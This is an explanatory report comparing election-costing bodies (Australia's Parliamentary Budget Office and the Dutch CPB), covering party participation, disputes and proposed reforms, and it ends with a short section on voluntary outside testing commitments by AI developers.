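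The government introduced the *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Parliamentary Budget Officer) Bill 2013* into the Parliament of Australia on 14 March 2013, and it became law in June. This time the Coalition supported the change. In a speech on the bill, Coalition MP Buchholz (2013) called it well overdue. Perhaps the Coalition found it easier to accept than the 2011 bill because the costings would come out only after the election.

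The *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Parliamentary Budget Officer) Act 2013* added section 64MA to the law governing the PBO. The section requires the PBO to produce what is now called the Election Commitments Report, which also adds up each party's promises. The threshold of five members applies to a party's numbers just before the caretaker period, and the allied Liberal and National parties count as one party. The Act defines an election commitment as a policy that a party has publicly announced it intends to have implemented after the election.

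The steps run as follows, according to the methodological appendix of the Parliamentary Budget Office's *2025 Election Commitments Report* (2025).

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 pm on the day before the election | Each party gives the PBO a list of its commitments |
| The day after the election | The PBO publishes the lists |
| 3 days after the caretaker period ends | The PBO sends each party its own version of the list and explains the differences |
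| 3 days after that | The party comments |
| At least 48 hours before publication | The party sees the costings of its commitments |
| 30 days after the caretaker period ends | The PBO publishes the report |

The *Parliamentary Service Amendment (Post-election Report) Act 2019* relaxed the last deadline, so the PBO may now publish later if the new parliament has not yet met.

A party gains little by withholding its list. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *2013 Post-election report* (2013) explains that the office must then publish a statement that the party has not provided one. The PBO also tracks announcements during the campaign and can put them in the report without the party's agreement, so the consent rule that protects parties between elections does not keep them out of it. It may also question people outside the party who helped to develop a policy. The 2013 changes also helped the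 PBO to get information from government departments during the caretaker period, and gave it access to tax data that it previously could not use.

The PBO goes beyond what the law requires by letting smaller parties and independents opt in. The law also leaves governments with an advantage, because promises they put into a budget shortly before calling an election become part of the baseline, and the report does not count them as election commitments. A governing party's platform can therefore look cheaper than the same promises would from the opposition.

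The first election under the new rules, in September 2013, showed why the voluntary service was not enough. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Caretaker period costings* (2013) lists requests from the Greens and none from Labor or the Coalition. Without section 64MA, the PBO would have had no duty to publish a costing for either side that could form a government.

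## Costings at Australian elections, 2013 to 2026

In Australian elections after 2013, the opposition has typically asked the PBO to cost its policies in private before the campaign, announced them over several weeks and published a total near the end. A governing party can get its figures from the Treasury and the Department of Finance instead. The public costing service for the campaign has fallen out of use. Parkinson found that the PBO received no requests for it in 2022 or 2025.

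Oppositions also decide when voters see their total. The Coalition published its total two days before the 2013 election. Labor, in opposition at the next three elections, published about a week before polling day in 2016 and 2019, but only two days before in 2022. Two days leaves rivals and journalists almost no time to check the figures, and many Australians have already voted by then. The PBO publishes its own total after the election, in the Election Commitments Report, which appeared 32 days after the election in 2019, 54 days after in 2022 and 48 days after in 2025.

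The PBO has greatly expanded the report, which now estimates the effect of each promise over a decade as well as over the forward estimates, and includes the effect on public debt. The PBO also publishes a separate costing document for every promise with a material cost or saving. Smaller parties and independents may join, as an independent review recommended in 2017, but few choose to. In 2025 only Helen Haines, an independent, did so, although more than a dozen other members and senators sat outside the three largest parties.

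The clearest known failure came in 2022, when the PBO allowed too little for departmental costs in several of its costings for Labor's platform. These are the costs of the staff, systems and offices needed to run a programme, as opposed to the money it pays out. After Labor won, several departments objected that they could not carry out its promises with the sums in the costings, and Parkinson agreed that these sums were materially too low. The PBO now consults departments more closely about what drives such costs. The post-election report offers little protection against this kind of mistake, because the PBO works out the costs both times.

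### The 2025 platforms

The Labor government was re-elected on 3 May 2025. The Parliamentary Budget Office assessed more than 2,000 announcements and included 637 in its report because they were public, specific and large enough to affect the budget. The Greens made 345 of them, the Coalition 214, Labor 63 and Haines 15. These counts are a poor measure of a platform's size, because one party may split a policy into ten promises while another announces it as one.

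The table gives the net effect of each large party's promises over the four years to 2028–29, in billions of Australian dollars. For the two balances, a plus sign means a smaller deficit.

| | Labor | Coalition | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying cash balance | +1.0 | +6.6 | −5.2 |
| Headline cash balance | −1.8 | +24.9 | −189.3 |
| Gross debt in 2028–29 | +1.8 | −35.9 | +192.3 |

In Australia, "the deficit" usually means the underlying cash balance, which excludes money the government lends or invests for policy purposes. The headline balance includes it. If the government borrows 10 billion dollars at 4 per cent and lends it to housing developers for ten years at 3 per cent, it pays 0.4 billion a year in interest and receives 0.3 billion. Over four years, the underlying balance worsens by 0.4 billion and the headline balance by 10.4 billion. If the developers repay the loan in the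 tenth year, the 10 billion returns to the headline balance, but long after the period that the parties' totals cover.

This explains most of the large gap between the two figures for the Greens. Their largest promise of this kind was a government-owned property developer, which would use public capital to buy land and build homes. Neither figure alone gives the cost of that plan. The headline figure counts the money as spent, although the state would own the homes. The underlying figure leaves out the investment, but the state would have to borrow for it, as the rise in gross debt shows. The plan's cost would depend largely on whether the homes kept their value.

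The choice of measure also affects the other two parties. Labor could truthfully say that its platform improved the budget, and its opponents could truthfully say the opposite, because Labor planned to lend and invest more for housing. The Coalition does better on the headline balance partly because seven of its promises would have cancelled existing loan and investment schemes.

Even on the underlying balance, the Greens' net figure of 5.2 billion does not reflect the scale of their plans, which would raise both revenue and spending by more than 4 per cent of national income by 2028–29. The plans include new taxes on billionaires and on the excess profits of large companies, and a modest error in estimating how either group would respond could easily exceed the net figure.

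A few of the printed totals for the Coalition do not match the yearly figures beside them. The printed total for the headline balance is 24.9 billion, but the four years add up to 24.2 billion. For the fiscal balance, a third measure that records income and expenses when they arise rather than when cash moves, the PBO printed 21.1 billion, but the four years add up to 10.3 billion.

#### Four years or ten

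The Coalition's platform would reduce the underlying deficit over the forward estimates but increase it later. By 2035–36 the deficit would be 1.3 per cent of national income, compared with an almost balanced budget on the baseline. Defence spending would rise to 3 per cent of national income over the decade. The Coalition had promised to keep tax revenue at or below 23.9 per cent of national income, which the baseline would exceed. The PBO took the promise literally and assumed tax cuts worth 141.3 billion dollars over the decade, without knowing which taxes the Coalition would cut. These cuts account for 1.0 percentage point of the 1.3 per cent deficit in 2035–36.

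Labor's ten-year result depends on the PBO's convention of treating a measure as permanent unless the party says otherwise. Labor had promised to spend less on consultants and contractors, and the PBO extended this saving beyond the forward estimates at an average of 2.5 billion dollars a year, or about 17.5 billion over the remaining seven years. Labor's whole platform improves the underlying balance by only 4.4 billion over the decade, so if the saving stopped after four years, the platform would worsen the balance by roughly 13 billion.

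#### The parties' own totals

Labor and the Coalition published totals for the forward estimates before polling day, but the Greens did not. The Coalition published last, with its costings online by 1 May, two days before the election and more than a week after early voting opened.

After the election the PBO compared its own totals with those of the two parties. The costings of some promises differed materially, but the combined differences were no more than 0.1 per cent of national income in any year, or about 3 billion dollars on the PBO's figures. That is small relative to the national budget, but larger than the net effect of Labor's platform over all four years.

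The close match is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a party and the PBO may only have used the same estimates. Non-government parties usually have PBO costings before they announce a policy, and for the government's promises the PBO reviews and extends work by the Treasury and the Department of Finance. The match is still useful to voters, because it suggests that neither party published figures very different from the official ones.

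### The dispute over public service jobs

The Coalition's main saving was a plan to shrink the public service by not replacing some of the people who left. To cost it, the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) had to know how many public servants there would be without the plan. The official pre-election budget outlook does not give that number, so the PBO inferred it. *Major party election commitments*, part of the PBO's report, sets out the calculation. The outlook projected that the wage bill, excluding defence, would fall by about 3 per cent over four years while average pay rose by about 10 per cent. A wage bill at 97 per cent of its original level, with average pay at 110 per cent, covers only about 88 per cent of the original staff. Using more exact figures, the PBO estimated that staff numbers would fall by around 13 per cent, or 22,500 people, without the plan.

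This reduced the saving credited to the Coalition. For example, if a hypothetical agency had 100 staff and the baseline already assumed it would shrink to 87, a party promising to reduce it to 80 would cut 20 jobs compared with today, but the PBO would count only 7 salaries as a saving.

The Coalition called this baseline "fictitious" because Labor ministers had publicly rejected such cuts. It argued that the PBO was discounting the Coalition's savings by comparing them with reductions the government did not intend to make. The Coalition wrote that if the PBO insisted on the baseline, it should also charge Labor with the cost of keeping the staff.

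The Coalition was probably right about what would happen. A budget includes only decisions the government has already made, so when a programme has funding for three years, the baseline excludes its staff after the third. Governments often extend such programmes. The PBO itself pointed out that the last 15 budgets had forecast a steep fall in departmental spending, and that later budgets raised those forecasts.

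The PBO could not legally have given the Coalition a different baseline, because the law ties it to the official outlook. It could hardly have charged Labor for keeping the jobs either, since it costs specific promises, and a minister's denial that jobs will go is not a funded plan to keep them. The baseline rule still favours a government, which can let its budget assume savings that it does not expect to make. The Dutch baseline, by contrast, makes some health care savings look larger.

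The two sides argued about this in June, when the Coalition sent formal comments on the draft report and the PBO printed them in an appendix. Voters could not consider the argument before the election.

### Parkinson's review

The parliamentary committee that oversees the PBO asked Parkinson for his review in September 2025. He had headed the Treasury from 2011 to 2014, so he knew the office from the government's side. He interviewed 15 of the 226 members of parliament, drawn from both houses, and spoke to heads of departments, members of the PBO's expert panel and senior economics journalists. Nearly all of them praised the PBO. Most were its clients or colleagues, and the 15 were a small share of parliament, so their views are good evidence that the people who deal with the office trust it, but not of what it does for voters.

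In the parliament that ended in 2025, the Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) received almost 3,000 requests, more than in any earlier parliament, and completed over 2,600. A request can contain several versions of a policy, and the PBO worked through 5,713 versions, about two per completed request. This is some of the best available evidence that the PBO influences promises before voters hear them, because members would have little reason to ask for a second version if the cost did not matter to them. Most requests are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often members chose the cheaper version.

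The PBO reissued fewer than 1 per cent of its costings in that parliament because of its own errors. The Congressional Budget Office, which costs bills for the US Congress, sets itself a similar limit. This figure covers only errors that were found and that the PBO accepted, and doesn't measure how close the estimates came to the eventual cost of the policies. A costing can be free of errors and still be far off because people respond to the policy in unexpected ways or because the assumptions were too rough. The PBO used to publish comparisons of selected costings with what happened, but it stopped in late 2021 to prepare for the election.

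#### Time and money

The PBO's official median time to answer a request was 15 working days in 2024–25. This excludes time on hold, such as while the PBO waited for the member to clarify the request or had agreed with the member to do other work first. The PBO put 41 per cent of requests on hold at some point that year, and the median with that time included was 22 days. It recorded 7 working days for one costing that the member had waited 108 working days to receive. Members told Parkinson that the full wait was what mattered to them, and some called the office a "black box" because they could not tell when their request would be finished.

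Parkinson blamed much of this on a lack of money. The PBO's ordinary budget has not grown in real terms since 2019, and in 2024–25 the office spent more than it received. It gets an extra $500,000 in election years, an amount that has not changed in more than a decade and has lost over a quarter of its real value. Parkinson said the problem persists because governments gain little from funding an office that mainly helps their opponents, and those opponents want it to have a larger budget only until they are in government.

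Sam Reinhardt, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, welcomed the review on 12 March 2026 and promised the committee a formal answer once the office had worked through the 23 recommendations (Reinhardt 2026, *Report release*).

In May the committee's chair, Josh Burns, told the House that it supported the PBO's request for another 1.9 million dollars a year and ten staff on top of its existing 44. The committee also wanted to double the election-year supplement to a million dollars. By then the average time for a costing had risen from 15 to 24 days, and requests in the first six months of the new parliament were 40 per cent higher than at the same stage of the previous one. Ministers decide whether to increase the PBO's funding and staff, and the committee can only make recommendations.

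### Did the PBO end the "black holes"?

In November 2022 the Labor member Julian Hill said the PBO had "in effect banished" the budget black holes that used to appear at elections. Parkinson quoted him with approval and reported that public debate was now less about costings and more about what policies were for. One official told Parkinson this was a massive improvement.

This is plausible because the Coalition's gap in 2010 came partly from plain accounting mistakes, and an opposition that takes its plans to the PBO beforehand would probably learn of such mistakes in private. One member also told Parkinson that the office's existence held them to a higher standard in their public statements.

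However, almost all of this is testimony from politicians and officials, and disputes over costings have continued since 2012. In 2013, after the PBO had opened, Labor ministers claimed to have found a hole in the Coalition's costings. In 2025 the Coalition accused the PBO of understating its savings. Parkinson himself wrote that parties sometimes dispute the office's figures before elections, in public or in private.

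One way to test Hill's claim is to compare what each party said its platform would cost with what the PBO found at each election. In 2025 the PBO put the differences at no more than 0.1 per cent of GDP. That limit allows differences of about 3 billion dollars a year, or 12 billion over four years, while the Coalition's gap in 2010 was 7.0 to 10.6 billion. The 2010 gap was larger relative to the economy, though not by much, because the economy was then about half its present size in dollars. The true differences in 2025 may have been far smaller than the limit, but the PBO's rounded statement does not prove that a gap like the one in 2010 could not happen again.

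Other changes could explain why there are fewer quarrels. The 2010 dispute mattered so much because a handful of independents had to choose a government. No federal election since has left that choice to independents in the same way. Labor's 2025 platform hardly changed the deficit, which gave opponents little to attack. The PBO may have encouraged Labor to be cautious, but ordinary electoral calculation may have done so too.

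### Publishing before the vote

If the PBO discourages careless promises, it does so mostly in advance, because parties know that a compulsory report will follow. The published report has little effect. The 2025 edition was more than 2,500 pages long, almost three times the length of the previous one, and received little attention. Parkinson noted that when a government has just been re-elected on policies its own departments costed, the report seems like old news. He advised the PBO to find out which parts people read and, if necessary, drop some of the rest.

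He did not recommend moving the report to before polling day, because that would require a change in the law, he expected the parties to resist it, and he did not think it currently feasible. During the 2025 campaign the PBO sent each large party a weekly list of the promises it had recorded, so that the parties could correct mistakes early. As a smaller step, he proposed that the PBO publish these lists during the campaign, with a warning that they were provisional. This would not require a change in the law.

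Such lists would tell voters what a party had promised, though not what it would cost. Staff would have to decide within days whether a candidate's remark at a rally was a promise or a hope, while the party officials who could tell them were busy campaigning. Parties that now correct the lists privately might start to contest them in public, and if the early lists were wrong, the PBO's reputation would suffer. Parkinson saw merit in exploring the idea but reached no firm conclusion.

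Victoria's Parliamentary Budget Office publishes weekly lists of commitments during state campaigns. The New South Wales office goes further, releasing costings when the parliamentary leaders notify it and publishing budget impact statements before the election. Voters there can see official figures when federal voters have only what the parties choose to release. The federal office would have a harder job doing this, since it has to cover hundreds of promises from several parties, including those that nobody submitted to it.

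#### One Nation in Victoria

Parties can still opt out of costings, as One Nation, a right-wing populist party, has done in the 2026 Victorian campaign. It could use the state's PBO because it has had a member in the upper house since 2022. HeadTopics' *One Nation Promises Real-Time Spending Tracker But Won't Release Policy Costings* reported that the party's state leader, Warren Pickering, refused to use the office or to publish costings before the election, due in November. He said that the office's projections had been inaccurate for a decade and that it lacked access to the information it needed. He wanted to audit the state's finances first and promised an online tracker of government spending once the party was in power.

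By then the Liberals had already obtained a costing of a One Nation plan from the Victorian PBO. One Nation's deputy leader, Colleen Harkin, had told reporters that the package for families, with help for pregnancy costs and sports vouchers for schoolchildren, would cost 136 million dollars over four years. The PBO put the cost at 688.7 million, including 471.3 million for the vouchers. One Nation then said that its figure had been for a single year, but four years at that rate come to 544 million, 144.7 million less than the PBO's figure.

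The federal PBO would have asked the Liberals to describe the plan as their own proposal before costing it. In Victoria the costing forced One Nation to correct a figure during the campaign, which the federal report could not have done until afterwards. But the party still did not join the process. Pickering refused a month later, giving the office's supposed unreliability as a reason. Xavier Rimmer, the head of the Victorian office, replied that parties had alternatives, but that only his service offered expertise, independence and figures that voters could compare across parties.

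## Dutch parties that refused and parties that came back, 2017 to 2026

One Nation's refusal in Victoria has Dutch precedents on a much larger scale. Eleven parties, a record, took part in the CPB's 2017 costing, but Geert Wilders's PVV did not. Ten took part in 2021, eight in 2023 and ten in 2025. The PVV won the 2023 election without a costing. *Doorrekening verkiezingsprogramma’s moet worden herzien* (Siegmann, 2024) points out that parties without a costing then held a majority in the lower house for the first time.

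### Parties, seats held and seats won

The number of parties taking part is a rough guide to uptake. Two of the eleven in 2017, VNL and the Vrijzinnige Partij, were in parliament only because members had left other parties, and neither won a seat at the election. In 2023 GroenLinks and the PvdA ran on a joint list, so they counted as one although both took part.

*Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), the CPB's evaluation of its 2021 edition, uses another measure, the share of seats that the participating parties had won at the previous election. This shows how much of the sitting parliament agreed to a costing. A third measure is the number of seats the participants went on to win. In the table, the shares for 2017 and 2021 come from the CPB's evaluation. The shares for 2023 and 2025 use the same method and the official results, which are also the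 source for the seats won.

| Election | Parties with a costing | Share of seats held beforehand | Seats won, of 150 | Main parties without a costing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 89% | 119 (79%) | PVV, Party for the Animals, 50PLUS |
| 2021 | 10 | 82% | 111 (74%) | PVV, FvD, Party for the Animals |
| 2023 | 8 | 69% | 72 (48%) | PVV, NSC, BBB, SP, DENK, FvD, Party for the Animals |
| 2025 | 10 | 66% | 106 (71%) | PVV, SP, FvD, DENK, Party for the Animals |

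FvD is a far-right party that first won seats in 2017. DENK, founded by two former PvdA members of parliament, campaigns for minority rights.

In 2025 the number of participating parties recovered, and so did the number of seats they won, but the share of seats they had held before the election fell again, to 66 per cent, the lowest on record. Between 1986 and 2021 that share was never below 81 per cent.

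The ten parties that took part in 2021 won 111 seats, and the eight that took part in 2023 won 72. The total fell mainly because voters moved to parties without a costing, above all the PVV and NSC. The SP, DENK and 50PLUS had also left the exercise, and Volt and JA21 had joined, but these changes would have lowered the total by only 7 seats if every party had kept its seats from 2021. Voters' moves account for the other 32.

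The recovery in 2025 also came mostly from changes in how people voted. NSC and BBB took part for the first time, but NSC won no seats and BBB won four. The eight parties that had also taken part in 2023 went from 72 seats to 102, mainly because D66, the CDA and JA21 gained seats.

Among the parties that could have taken part, the share that did fell from about three-quarters in 2021 to half in 2023, then rose to two-thirds in 2025. In 2021, according to the CPB's *Charted Choices 2022-2025*, ten of the 13 parties it invited accepted. In 2023 the CPB invited every party that had won seats in 2021, which makes 16 if GroenLinks-PvdA counts as one, and eight accepted. In 2025 ten of the 15 parties that had won seats in 2023 took part.

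No party that gave up costing has returned to it. The PVV took part in 2010 and 2012, the SP from 2002 to 2021, and DENK in 2017 and 2021. None of the three took part in 2025. BBB and NSC took part for the first time that year.

### The PVV's long absence

According to *Charted Choices 2018–2021* (2017), the CPB invited every party with a seat in parliament in mid-October 2016, so the PVV could have taken part. The party's draft manifesto, *Nederland weer van ons!* (2016), fitted on one page. It proposed closing the borders to asylum seekers and to migrants from Islamic countries, and spending the money saved on ordinary Dutch people. The manifesto did not explain why the party wanted no costing.

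DutchNews' *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) wrongly reported that the PVV "has always refused" to have its manifesto costed. CPB and PBL's *Keuzes in Kaart 2013-2017* covers the party's measures in the same detail as the other parties'. The PVV's measures included a cut of 0.6 billion euros in defence spending, partly by reducing the number of fighter jets from 68 to 52.

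The PVV's position in coalition politics may explain why it took part in 2012 but not in 2017. From 2010 to 2012 it supported a minority government of the VVD and the CDA, so it had reason to show both parties that its sums added up. By 2017 the other large parties had ruled out governing with Wilders, which left the PVV no large party to convince. This would fit the earlier evidence that coalition partners were the audience that mattered most. It does not explain why the PVV still stayed away in 2023, when the VVD no longer ruled him out.

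### Reasons the other parties gave

BIJ1, a small anti-racist party of the radical left, published one of the fullest statements by a refusing party (BIJ1, 2022), which concerns the 2021 election. BIJ1 had no seats before that election, so under its rule the CPB would not have invited the party even if it had wanted to take part.

BIJ1 regarded the figures as useless, mainly because the models fail to predict crises and assume that the economy must grow and the present system will continue. It quoted the CPB's admission after the 2008 financial crisis that forecasters would probably miss the next one too. The point about crises is a weak argument against comparing parties, since an unforeseen crisis would upset every party's figures, and BIJ1 itself noted that the CPB claims value only for the comparison. The objection about growth is stronger, because a party that wants an economy without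 growth gets little from a model that treats lower growth as a bad result.

The other objection, which better models would not answer, was that costing replaces politics with bookkeeping. BIJ1 argued that parties become more interested in differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between them than in society.

Larger parties gave similar reasons in August 2023, as the deadline to sign up passed. Lilian Marijnissen, the leader of the SP, did not want to join a tug of war over a percentage point of economic growth, DutchNews reported. The Party for the Animals said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money" and that growth was at the heart of many problems. Pieter Omtzigt, then an independent member of parliament, thought the CPB had too much influence on politics and policy.

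The SP's reason deserves some scepticism. The party had objected to the models before 2002 and then worked with them for six elections. Its seats fell from 14 in 2017 to 9 in 2021 although it had its manifesto costed both times, so it may have concluded that the effort brought no benefit.

DutchNews' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* later summed up the refusing parties' case as an objection to "neo liberal" models that look only at money. That describes the left-wing refusers reasonably well but fits the PVV and FvD poorly. BBB was in a different position again, as it was simply late with its plans, according to *Het doorrekenen van verkiezingsprogramma’s komt voort uit een dwaas maakbaarheidsgeloof* (Jaspers, 2023), a column published three days after the deadline.

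A party can refuse the full exercise and still want the CPB's estimates, as FvD did. Before the 2021 edition, the CPB offered to examine large reforms in advance, and Overvest and colleagues list FvD among the seven parties that used the offer. FvD then declined to have its whole programme assessed, so it had an estimate for the reform it cared about, but its opponents had no total to quote.

#### Time and workload

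The 2023 timetable made it hard for a new party to take part. According to the CPB's *Routekaart Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028*, the bureau first met with the parties on 4 August, five days before registration closed. Omtzigt announced his new party, NSC, later that month. DutchNews counted NSC among the parties that declined, but it did not yet exist at the deadline. Given his criticism of the models, Omtzigt probably would not have signed up anyway.

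Even with more time, the work is heavy. In the 2021 edition the CPB costed 1,457 measures in three months, 25 per cent more than in 2017. Parties that also wanted an environmental costing had to deal with PBL separately. According to Overvest and colleagues, the two agencies used different baselines and deadlines and reported effects for different years, the CPB for 2025 and PBL for 2030. A party that changed a measure for one agency then had to work out how to handle the change with the other. Participants found the combination slow and prone to error.

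Siegmann, an economist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that costing burdens parties more than ever relative to their size. The Dutch vote has split among more parties, so the average party has fewer people to spare. Many no longer have a policy department and spend their money on marketing. He adds that a costing almost never brings good news, which makes the effort feel even greater.

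Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. JA21 took part in 2025 with one seat in the outgoing parliament, as did Volt with two and the SGP and the ChristenUnie with three each. The PVV, the largest party with 37 seats, did not take part. A shortage of staff is a believable excuse for a tiny party, but the PVV could have found the people if it had wanted to.

The CPB has little direct evidence on why parties refuse. For the 2022 evaluation, it asked to interview the ten participants and the three parties that had declined to take part. Seven replied, all of them participants: the VVD, CDA, D66, GroenLinks, PvdA, ChristenUnie and SGP. They praised the staff and mostly found the exercise useful, and all seven took part again in 2023. The three participants that did not reply, the SP, DENK and 50PLUS, did not take part in 2023.

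### Did refusal cost votes?

The 2023 result suggests that Dutch voters do not reliably punish parties that go without a costing. Without one, the PVV went from 17 seats to 37, NSC won 20 in its first election, and BBB rose from one to seven. Of the eight lists with a costing, only GroenLinks-PvdA gained seats. The PVV was well behind the leading parties in the polls until the last two weeks of the campaign, so much of its rise came after the CPB had published a report that did not cover the party.

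The other refusing parties did badly, though. The SP fell from nine seats to five, FvD from eight to three and the Party for the Animals from six to three. In 2025 the PVV lost 11 seats, again without a costing, while FvD gained four. Results were also mixed for the parties that took part: D66 gained 17 seats and NSC lost all 20. Together, the parties with a costing lost 32 seats in 2023 and gained seven in 2025. Bolhuis found that taking part brought no electoral reward up to 2017, and the later results give no reason to revise that finding.

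The PVV's results allow a small test, because the party has run both with and without a costing. With a costing it won 24 seats in 2010 and 15 in 2012. Without one it won 9 in 2006, 20 in 2017, 17 in 2021, 37 in 2023 and 26 in 2025. It averaged about 20 seats with a costing and 22 without, but its results varied far more than that within each group.

The 2023 election showed that the reputational norm was too weak to stop a party from winning without a costing. It did not prove that costing has no effect on voters. The campaign turned largely on migration and distrust of the government, and nobody knows whether the PVV would have won more or fewer seats if the CPB had published figures for its plans. But the next time other parties had to decide whether to take part, they knew that a party could refuse and still win.

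#### What voters told pollsters

Siegmann cites a survey by the television programme EenVandaag, published on the same day as the CPB's 2023 report, in which voters said the costings were important. Its headline mentioned discontent with parties that had not taken part. Two weeks later, those parties won more than half of the seats.

The survey is evidence of a norm, because respondents say parties ought to have their plans costed. It doesn't show that they vote accordingly, which is what would make a party lose votes by refusing. A voter may want every party to have its plans costed and still care more about asylum policy. People who answer political surveys are also probably more interested in politics than the average voter.

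#### The press and rival parties

The Irish Times' *Let’s follow the Dutch and fact check party policies before voting*, written during the 2017 campaign, said that parties that stay out of the costing get bad press, which pushes them to join at the next election. This had happened to GroenLinks after 1989, but it has happened less often since. Of the three parties that declined in 2017, only 50PLUS joined in 2021. The PVV, FvD and the Party for the Animals declined in 2021, and none of them joined in 2023 or 2025.

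Parties that stayed out faced some pressure. Jaspers wrote that critics mocked BBB on Twitter in 2023 for being late with its plans. Two years later Jaspers complained that parties with a costing form a "cordon sanitaire" around those without one by treating them as not serious. But this kind of pressure works best when only one party stays out. In 2023 half of the invited parties did, so voters could no longer treat a party's absence as an especially bad sign, which is the inference that pushes parties to take part according to the theory of disclosure.

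A party that refuses may still have its manifesto costed by someone else. In 2023 Wim Suyker, a former CPB economist, costed manifestos himself, using the CPB's method. Bomhoff (2023), in *Waarom Eduard Bomhoff de voorkeur geeft aan een partij*, reports that Suyker found BBB's plans would raise the deficit to 4.5 per cent of national income, and calls this fine ammunition for BBB's opponents. Siegmann says that Suyker's work drew a lot of attention to the parties' finances. But Suyker had no list of measures from BBB, so the party could dispute his assumptions more easily than participants can dispute the CPB's figures.

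#### Coalition talks

Up to 2017 the LPF was the only party to enter coalition talks without a costing. In the talks of early 2024, three of the four parties (the PVV, NSC and BBB) had none, which Siegmann called a low point. The fourth, the VVD, was willing to govern with them, much as the CDA and the VVD had been with the LPF in 2002. In both cases the parties without a costing had too many seats to ignore. In 2024 they held 64 of the coalition's 88 seats.

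D66, the VVD and the CDA, which formed a coalition after the 2025 election, had all had their manifestos costed. According to CPB and PBL, the three parties also requested the analysis of their coalition agreement themselves, whereas in 2024 the request had come from the lower house. The norm seems to have recovered among governing parties, but costing probably had little to do with the choice of partners. Wilders, the PVV's leader, had brought down the previous government in June 2025, which was reason enough for the other parties to avoid him. The other five parties without a costing had only 18 seats between them.

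### NSC and BBB join in 2025

The CPB noted that NSC and BBB were taking part for the first time but did not say why. Several circumstances had changed, and some explain the parties' decisions better than others.

Both elections came early. The government fell 138 days before the vote in 2023 and 148 days before it in 2025, and the extra ten days do not explain why parties came back. The parties themselves had changed much more. In the summer of 2023 BBB had one member in the lower house and NSC did not yet exist. By 2025 BBB had seven seats and NSC had 20, and both had more than a year of experience in government, where ministers work with the CPB's figures all the time.

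NSC had also lost its best-known critic of the CPB when Omtzigt left politics in April 2025. The party submitted its measures under other leaders. It probably could not have done so while he led it, because it was built around his distrust of models.

The CPB also made taking part easier for the 2025 edition by giving inexperienced parties more help and coordinating better with PBL, as the 2022 evaluation had recommended. This may have helped, but the SP and DENK, which knew the process well, still stayed out.

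Fear of losing votes is the least convincing explanation, at least for NSC. Verian's *Zetelpeiling* (2025), a poll that converts voting intentions into seats, put the party at 0.4 per cent in September and 0.3 per cent in October, too little for a single seat, so it had almost no votes left to lose from a bad costing. Its costing was unflattering, with public debt in 2060 well above the baseline.

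BBB's 2025 plans would have left public spending in 2030 about 1.1 billion euros below the baseline and taxes about 1.0 billion below it, which is close to neutral for the budget. In 2023, Suyker's unofficial estimate had put the deficit under its plans at 4.5 per cent. The comparison is loose because the manifestos, baselines and methods all differed, but the change is what one would expect if a party budgets more carefully once it knows the CPB will publish the results. BBB could also have become more cautious in government, or have left its expensive promises out of the plans it submitted.

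### Proposals for change

The 2022 evaluation already suggested reconsidering how the exercise is set up, because of recurring irritation about the rules and complaints about its narrow scope, but the CPB kept the basic design. Several interviewees thought that some parties submitted measures they did not really support, or left out ones they did.

Siegmann made the most far-reaching proposal in an article of September 2024, following a round-table discussion organised by the Vrije Universiteit and the research institute of the CDA. He recommended that the CPB separate what it can calculate fairly reliably, such as spending per policy area, from the results of economic models, and describe the model results mostly in words. He also recommended that it show whether parties would meet long-term targets that the country has already accepted, such as those for climate and defence, and that it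 estimate the budget effect of manifestos without the parties' involvement.

Only the third would change who can refuse. A party could no longer avoid costing by citing a lack of time or staff. It could keep control of its figures by including a clear financial section in its manifesto; otherwise the CPB would make its own assumptions. Siegmann thinks this would also end what he calls "free beer", where a party's costing team adds clever measures that look good in the models. His example is a higher tax on foreign companies, which raises money without harming the country's competitiveness in the models.

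Australia's federal PBO has refused to do costings in the name of a party that has not taken part, and the CPB would have faced the same difficulty. According to Siegmann, most Dutch parties had no financial section in their 2023 manifestos. The CPB would have had to guess the size or start date of a promised tax cut and publish the guess two weeks before the vote. A party with bad figures could have said, with some justification, that the government's economists had costed a plan it never proposed. The parties would also have lost the chance to test ideas in private. Suyker could do such work without these risks because he was a private citizen, but his estimates also carried less authority as a result.

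Limiting the exercise to direct budget effects, as Siegmann proposes, would reduce the guessing. It would also remove much of what the SP and the Party for the Animals objected to, since there would be no growth figures. They would lose their strongest argument for staying out, and whether they then took part would make it clearer if that argument had been sincere.

The CPB adopted part of this in 2025, when it restored the long-term figures and, with PBL, rated the parties on climate and nitrogen. It did not adopt the third recommendation. Participation stayed voluntary, the bureau again worked only from lists that the parties supplied, and the Netherlands has not made costing a legal duty, as Belgium has. The PVV, which tied with D66 for the most seats, at 26, again went into the election without official figures.

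## Outside scrutiny of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Independent monitors, meaning outside bodies that examine AI developers' systems or claims and report what they find, have mostly needed the developers' consent, as the CPB needs a party's consent to cost its manifesto. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it began letting independent testers try early versions of its models before release with GPT-4 in 2023. That July, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had also submitted its models to independent evaluators.

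### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House that had no legal force. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Researchers later scored the 16 companies on how far they had kept their word, using what each had made public. The average was 53 per cent, according to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page that summarises the results. The first seven companies averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent. The scores also varied by type of commitment:

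| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero, of 16 | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 | Several |
| Red teaming | 62% | 3 | OpenAI (100%) |
| Watermarking AI output | 48% | 6 | Google (85%) |
| Third-party reporting | 34.4% | 8 | OpenAI (100%) |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 | Anthropic (75%) |

Testing by outsiders falls under the commitment on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under third-party reporting, the companies promised only to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards. Half of the companies scored zero on third-party reporting, and the other half averaged about 69 per cent.

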